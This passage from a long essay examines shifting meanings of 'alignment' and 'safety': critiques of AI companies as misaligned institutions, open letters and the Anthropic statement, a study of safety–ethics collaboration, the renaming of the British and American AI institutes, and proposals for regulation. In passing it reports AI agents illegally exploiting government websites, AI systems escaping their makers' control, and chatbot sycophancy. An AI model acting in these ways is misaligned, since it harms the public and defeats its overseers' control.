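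The other critic, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, thought the medallists had said too little. Doğan answered "Well, of course" to the claim that companies and mathematicians have different goals, since nobody had reason to expect a giant corporation to share a profession's aims. Doğan added that universities had been using the proxy for decades, hiring people on the length of their publication lists and counting papers and citations. Doğan found it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently.

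By this reasoning, mathematics had its own alignment problem before OpenAI arrived. Doğan wanted the medallists to use their influence to change how the profession rewards people. That would be a sensible use of the institutional sense of "alignment problem" because it gives mathematicians something they can do, but it takes them further from the risks of advanced AI.

### When the institution builds the AI

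Mathematicians were mostly complaining about what AI companies do to mathematics. In 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that the companies developing the most advanced AI have an institutional alignment problem of their own.

Casper looked in the companies for three traits that safety researchers fear in an AI system: seeking power, hiding information and resisting correction. The companies were seeking money, computing hardware and political influence. They chose carefully what to publish and had employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Casper's example of resisting correction was OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and employees and investors applied enough pressure to bring Altman back and restructure the board.

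Casper's comparison centres on concealment and resistance to correction, so this institutional sense of "alignment problem" keeps the part of the original meaning that makes people fear loss of control. The company's faults are also directly relevant to the danger from AI, because staff and investors who can overturn a board's decision about its chief executive may also be able to overturn a decision to stop training a dangerous system.

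A reader who worked at Google DeepMind replied that most of these points would apply equally to individual safety researchers, who also need money and whose values do not represent humanity's. Casper answered that no researcher has a company's intelligence, money and power, and that a small error in a goal does less harm when whoever pursues it has less power. That is a good answer about scale, but the reader was right that a standard everyone fails does not help in deciding which company to trust.

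Casper wanted to make criticism of the companies more acceptable among AI safety researchers, many of whom worked for them, but did not call for the companies to close. Casper also thought that Anthropic prioritized safety much more than its rivals did. In November 2026, Casper signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) and released it on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build AI systems that can build better AI systems, while warning that such systems could "escape human control". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. The Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), calls the signatories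 a "rare coalition". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists further charges from it, including that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement does not use the word "alignment", but it still makes an institutional accusation, that a company's conduct departs from its professed purpose. Like Couldry, the signatories took the company's warnings seriously and blamed it for carrying on despite them. Unlike the medallists, they also named a danger specific to advanced AI.

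The people who signed have little else in common. They include Nate Soares of MIRI and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI ethics organisation. Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against several of the movements that gave rise to AI safety, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

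The demand was vaguer than the accusation, because the signatories urged people to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power without saying how. Protesters made a more specific demand. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a crowd of more than 100 outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the share sale, calling for a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. Anthropic replied that it had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors would have to compete on safety too. The sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion.

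The coalition gained outsiders while the field lost some of its unity. Nolan reports that AI safety researchers had been among Anthropic's closest allies for most of its existence, but that some prominent figures now openly treated the company as a threat. A letter criticising "misaligned companies" in general might have caused less conflict, but every company could have ignored it more easily.

Two of the 25 medallists who signed the mathematics declaration, Peter Scholze and James Maynard, also signed the later statement about Anthropic. About a dozen of the roughly 90 people on that statement's published list are mathematicians. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a complaint about an institution can lead people to act on loss of control. It is weak evidence, because only two of the 25 signed both, and a third medallist, David Mumford, signed the Anthropic statement without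 being one of the 25. Scholze and Maynard may also have worried about advanced AI long before September.

### Letters about advanced AI in other words

Earlier letters about advanced AI used more ordinary language and attracted larger or more mixed groups, so the institutional sense of "alignment" is not the only way to bring people together.

| Letter | Use of "alignment" | What the signatories asked for | Danger they named from advanced AI |
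|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Aligned" once, in a list of qualities AI systems should have | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Loss of control of civilisation |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Global priority for reducing the risk | Human extinction |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Loss of control and extinction |
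| Mathematicians' declaration, September 2026 | For a conflict between companies' goals and a profession's | Urgent attention | None |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | None | Rejection of the company's attempt to amass power | AI that escapes human control |

The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement. The extinction statement, which MIRI's *The Problem* quotes in full, is a single sentence that ranks the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Signing was easy because it did not require their companies to change anything.

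The Statement on Superintelligence asked for far more, and the heads of the leading companies did not sign. But more than 100,000 people did, including people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement described what the companies were trying to build and asked for a ban, without first trying to persuade people that companies and AI systems have a common fault.

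Five letters are too few to settle which vocabulary works best, and each had advantages unrelated to its wording. The medallists wrote in the same week as the Navier–Stokes result, and Hendrycks's coalition timed its statement for the largest share sale in history. These letters are also well known because they attracted attention. There may be a letter about misaligned institutions that hardly anyone signed, and it would be difficult to find. An organiser with a large mailing list could get better evidence by writing two versions of the next letter, only one of which calls the companies "misaligned", and sending each to a random half of the list. The organiser could then compare how many people from outside AI safety signed each version.

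The pause letter is a more direct test of one hope for the institutional sense, that criticism of companies will unite AI safety with AI ethics. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models published a critical reply. They argued that AI was already doing harm, that people and companies were responsible for it, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from this. They wanted rules to make companies open about their systems and to protect workers from exploitation.

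Both sides blamed the companies. The pause letter criticized an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories, and Gebru and her colleagues blamed the profit motive. The two sides still did not form an alliance, because they disagreed about which harms deserved attention and whether the worst of them was realistic. Calling the companies misaligned would not have resolved either disagreement.

### One word in two research fields

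Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics already share the word "alignment". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, argue that safety researchers use it for a problem of control and ethics researchers for a problem of justice. To measure how often the two groups work together, they used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the other 9.5% as mixed. Roytburg and Miller classified authors the same way, using all of each person's papers, and then looked at who had written papers together.

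Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The separate figures are 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Those two figures combine to exactly 83.1% if one counts only ties between specialists, excluding everyone with a mixed record. But people with a mixed record were 51% of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. So specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other, but about half of the regular authors have done some work that touches both. A single keyword from the other field is enough for an author's record to count as mixed.

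Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics specialists. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration would exist without any division between the fields, because a few authors have very many co-authors. A better sign of the division is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks.

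A shared vocabulary does not remove the reasons AI safety and AI ethics researchers keep apart. Ethics researchers argue that work on remote catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers complain that demands for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could both call Facebook misaligned and still disagree about which of its faults to study, and how.

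Roytburg and Miller recommend practical arrangements, such as joint conference sessions and a shared test in which a model must both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups fairly. These would serve the same purpose as Grinnell's collecting instructions at the Berkeley museum. The study has no year-by-year figures for collaboration, so it is unclear whether the fields moved closer together as the institutional sense of "alignment" spread. Researchers could find out by calculating the collaboration figure for each year and checking whether papers that apply "alignment" to institutions have more mixed teams than other papers.

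### Voters' concerns before the November 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave campaigners another chance to bring people together over AI. Before the vote, Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had become an issue in major campaigns, and AP-NORC found that most Democrats and most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

Objections to data centres are complaints about institutions, and campaigners can make them without using a term from AI research. The same is true of objections about jobs and children, the themes that did best when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages a year earlier.

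Whether such concern helps with loss of control depends on what voters will count as success. A law that protected workers' jobs might satisfy many of them without making an advanced AI system any easier to correct. But AP-NORC's respondents thought it was about as important for the government to keep AI under human control as to protect workers, so campaigners have good reason to ask for both in the same bill.

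## How governments and companies have used the wider and looser meanings

If "alignment" or "safety" is defined loosely enough, the people who run an AI company or government agency can move a team's staff and money away from preventing catastrophe without changing the team's name. A politician who dislikes one meaning of the word can also attack all the work done under it. In 2023, critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of letting the meaning of "alignment" drift, and in 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes.

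### "Alignment" as product development

In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argued that alignment work at these companies "often turns into product development in disguise". Dai attributed this to the usual method of training chatbots on human preferences, in which developers adjust the chatbot towards the answers that a reward model predicts people will prefer. This method makes a chatbot less likely to help with a crime and also more pleasant to use, so a company can call both results alignment.

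Christiano defined alignment narrowly, as an AI trying to do what a person wants. Dai found this definition "deceptively convenient". It assumes that the person's wants are clear and harmless. A company selling a chatbot can avoid asking whether they are, because it only needs to know what most customers like. So the drift that Dai described began with the narrow sense of "alignment problem", and people who call corporations misaligned did not contribute to it.

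The essay makes two more specific complaints, one of which is about whose values the companies chose. Both trained their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which Dai thought reasonable aims for a chatbot. But averaging people's opinions of what those words mean is easier than handling serious disagreement or working out which values would prevent a catastrophe.

The other complaint is that preference training changes how a chatbot sounds more than what it can do, although dangerous capabilities were the original worry. Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both invented a shy, diligent "Mei" who resented her parents' high expectations. The companies had taught their models to avoid racial slurs, but the models still produced the stereotype. Two replies are only an anecdote, but they illustrate well the difference between what a model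 sounds like and what it can do.

Dai did not accuse the researchers of bad faith, and thought most people at OpenAI probably cared about more than money. But Dai argued that an organisation's objectives can differ from those of its staff, and that revenue would always influence what the company built. Dai used this argument about a misaligned institution to ask whether anyone was really working on extinction risk.

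The essay shows that companies had a motive to divert alignment research, but it doesn't measure whether they did. That would require figures on how researchers divided their time before and after the chatbots went on sale. Commercial success may also have paid for research that safety researchers wanted anyway. Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment team, helped develop preference training years before these chatbots existed.

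Anthropic's researchers now also use "aligned" for behaviour that a paying customer might not want. In a 2026 study of simulated consulting firms, they described teams of AI agents as "more effective but less aligned" than single agents, because the teams served the client better but followed Claude's constitution less closely. One paper can't show which meaning is more common inside the company. Dai's question about whose values count also still applies, because Anthropic writes the constitution.

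OpenAI has meanwhile tried to make its models less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear, a fault one would expect from training on people's approval. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), two New York University researchers who run a system of AI agents that values companies, report a side effect in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. They found that OpenAI's latest model kept to its positions more firmly and gave gloomier assessments of financial markets than before, which they assume OpenAI did not intend. A company can work against flattery for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both, and outsiders cannot tell which from the word "alignment".

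### Britain's institute drops "safety"

The closest parallel in government is the phrase "AI safety", which some people had come to use for biased or offensive chatbots as well as for catastrophes. The British and American cases are evidence about that phrase, so they can only suggest what might happen to "alignment".

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office. In the same release, the government announced an agreement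 with Anthropic on using AI in public services and promised that public confidence in AI would lead to economic growth.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told the UK Parliament in a statement that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Other parts of his department dealt with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. If this account is right, the loose meaning of "safety" had misled people about the institute's research but had not changed it.

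Others criticised the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" by it, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, warning that security weaknesses in advanced models could put national security at risk.

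These critics come mostly from the AI ethics side, and their subject was the one excluded. Kyle's statement to Parliament was more reassuring to people worried about loss of control. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said the country must not ignore such risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

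The press release did not mention this danger. Every example in it involved a person using AI to hurt somebody, which is also what the word "security" suggests. Someone who read only the release would think of the institute as protection against criminals and hostile states, and might never learn that it also had to consider AI systems that act against their operators.

### The American institute and the order against "woke AI"

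The United States made a similar change in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to slides from NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the institute. The center would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. CIO Dive quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

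Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission had survived under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would look more at commercial AI's potential but continue to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. Carvao and MacKenzie could both be right, since an agency can keep running the same tests while the government gives the results less weight.

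President Trump attacked bias work more directly the following month. In an order signed on 23 July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he criticized an AI model for changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. He criticized another for allegedly stating that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, though officials are to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. It does not apply to models sold to anyone else. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) quotes his explanation at the signing: Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

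The order objects to values that developers have trained into their models, which is close to what companies mean by alignment, though it mentions neither "AI safety" nor "alignment". A researcher could describe the picture generator's failure as an ordinary case of Goodhart's law, in which a target for diverse images overrode the user's wish for accurate ones. The order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI", using "existential" for a fault in a chatbot when safety researchers usually reserve the word for human extinction.

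### Whether the wide meaning provoked the changes

There is some evidence that widening "safety" to cover what a chatbot may say gave politicians who disliked that idea a reason to distrust the word. The British government made a point of saying that its institute would not work on bias or speech, and Lutnick complained of censorship.

But Lutnick also complained about regulation. He would still have objected to an institute that studied only extinction and never mentioned bias if its findings slowed American companies down. Britain is a harder case, because the same Labour government was in office before and after the change. But its announcement came days after an international AI summit in Paris, and Fortune (2025) described Kyle's message as very similar to the Trump administration's warnings against being too cautious about AI.

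The timing also favours the political explanation. People had been using "safety" loosely for years, but both institutes kept the word in their names until Trump returned to office in January 2025, and both dropped it within five months of his return.

This American administration also changes names for reasons unrelated to loose meanings. No one had complained that "artificial intelligence" was too closely associated with bias, but in September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

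Most likely, politics caused the changes, and the wide meaning of "safety" influenced how ministers justified them and what they excluded. Internal papers from early 2025 could test this. If they show that officials proposed new names because they kept having to explain that the institutes did not police speech, the wide meaning would be more to blame.

### Work on advanced AI after the renamings

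The American centre continued to test advanced models. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government examine models before their public release. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the announcement followed reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. This was a considerable change from Lutnick's complaint about regulation a year earlier.

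By that autumn, more than a year after "safety" was removed from its name, the centre was also working on loss of control. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October NIST and two American security agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with "rogue" AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

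The centre's current remit could still leave gaps. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, evaluations of national security risks will concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated might not qualify, and until recently many people would have counted loss of control among them. The centre must also help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, even though its job includes looking for faults in that technology.

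The US centre's greatest weakness is a lack of money and leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the centre had no permanent director. The government had hired one in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared this would let politicians alter or suppress findings, while others hoped it would bring the centre more influence and funding.

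The same report says the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim may be too broad, since a list of publications from NIST includes later guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. Members of Congress were asking about reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and a shortage of those reports would matter more to the public than a shortage of guidance.

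The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in the same year, so the change cannot explain the gap in funding. There is no good evidence from either country that loose vocabulary took resources away from work on the safety of advanced AI. The British government responded to the wider meaning by rejecting the part about bias and keeping the part about catastrophe. That was a bigger loss for people who wanted AI safety and AI ethics to work together than for people who cared only about loss of control.

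### What attention to law and incentives can add

Calling institutions misaligned may also help AI safety by making people ask what a company gains from careful behaviour and what the law could do about it. On the legal question, Dhar and Sedoc argue that governments should regulate how people use AI instead of demanding guarantees about how it will behave, because no current AI system can be guaranteed to act as people intend.

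Dhar and Sedoc's evidence comes from DBOT, a system they built to value companies the way Aswath Damodaran does, a colleague known for his work on valuation. If asked about the same company several times in two days, with no new information, Damodaran would give the same answer each time, but DBOT gives different ones. About a third of its valuations differ from their average by more than roughly 7%. Dhar and Sedoc worked hard to reduce this variation but could not eliminate it.

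They want regulators to decide how much variation is acceptable for each use. An architect might welcome several designs for a house, but a patient would not want several diagnoses. A financial service might have to disclose how much its answers vary, and a companion chatbot might have to verify users' ages and detect when someone is at risk. Their model is the finance industry, where fines in the 1990s and the laws that followed led banks to create compliance departments that could look for foreseeable harm before a regulator found it.

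Variation is only part of the alignment problem, though, because a system that gave the same harmful advice every time would still be misaligned. Rules on use also come too late for harm that occurs while a company is still training or testing a model, the stage that NIST's October guidance addresses. Dhar and Sedoc's own opening example is Anthropic's report that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. Another prohibition would not have influenced the agents, although the prospect of a large fine might have led the company to supervise them more closely.

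Dhar and Sedoc also write that AI companies have no compliance departments because they have no regulations to comply with, but this was no longer true when they wrote it. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who disclose such dangers. That protection makes sense only if a company may want to hide what its staff know, so the law treats the company's incentives as part of the danger. The strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for them, so publicity and employees' disclosures will probably have more effect.

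None of this depends on calling companies misaligned. Dhar and Sedoc use "alignment problem" for AI systems, and legislators were writing rules for dangerous industries long before the phrase existed. But anyone who thinks of an AI company as an institution with its own target will notice how unevenly governments apply pressure. Under the order against "woke AI", a company that breaks the neutrality rules and fails to fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. When reports spread in September 2026 of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.
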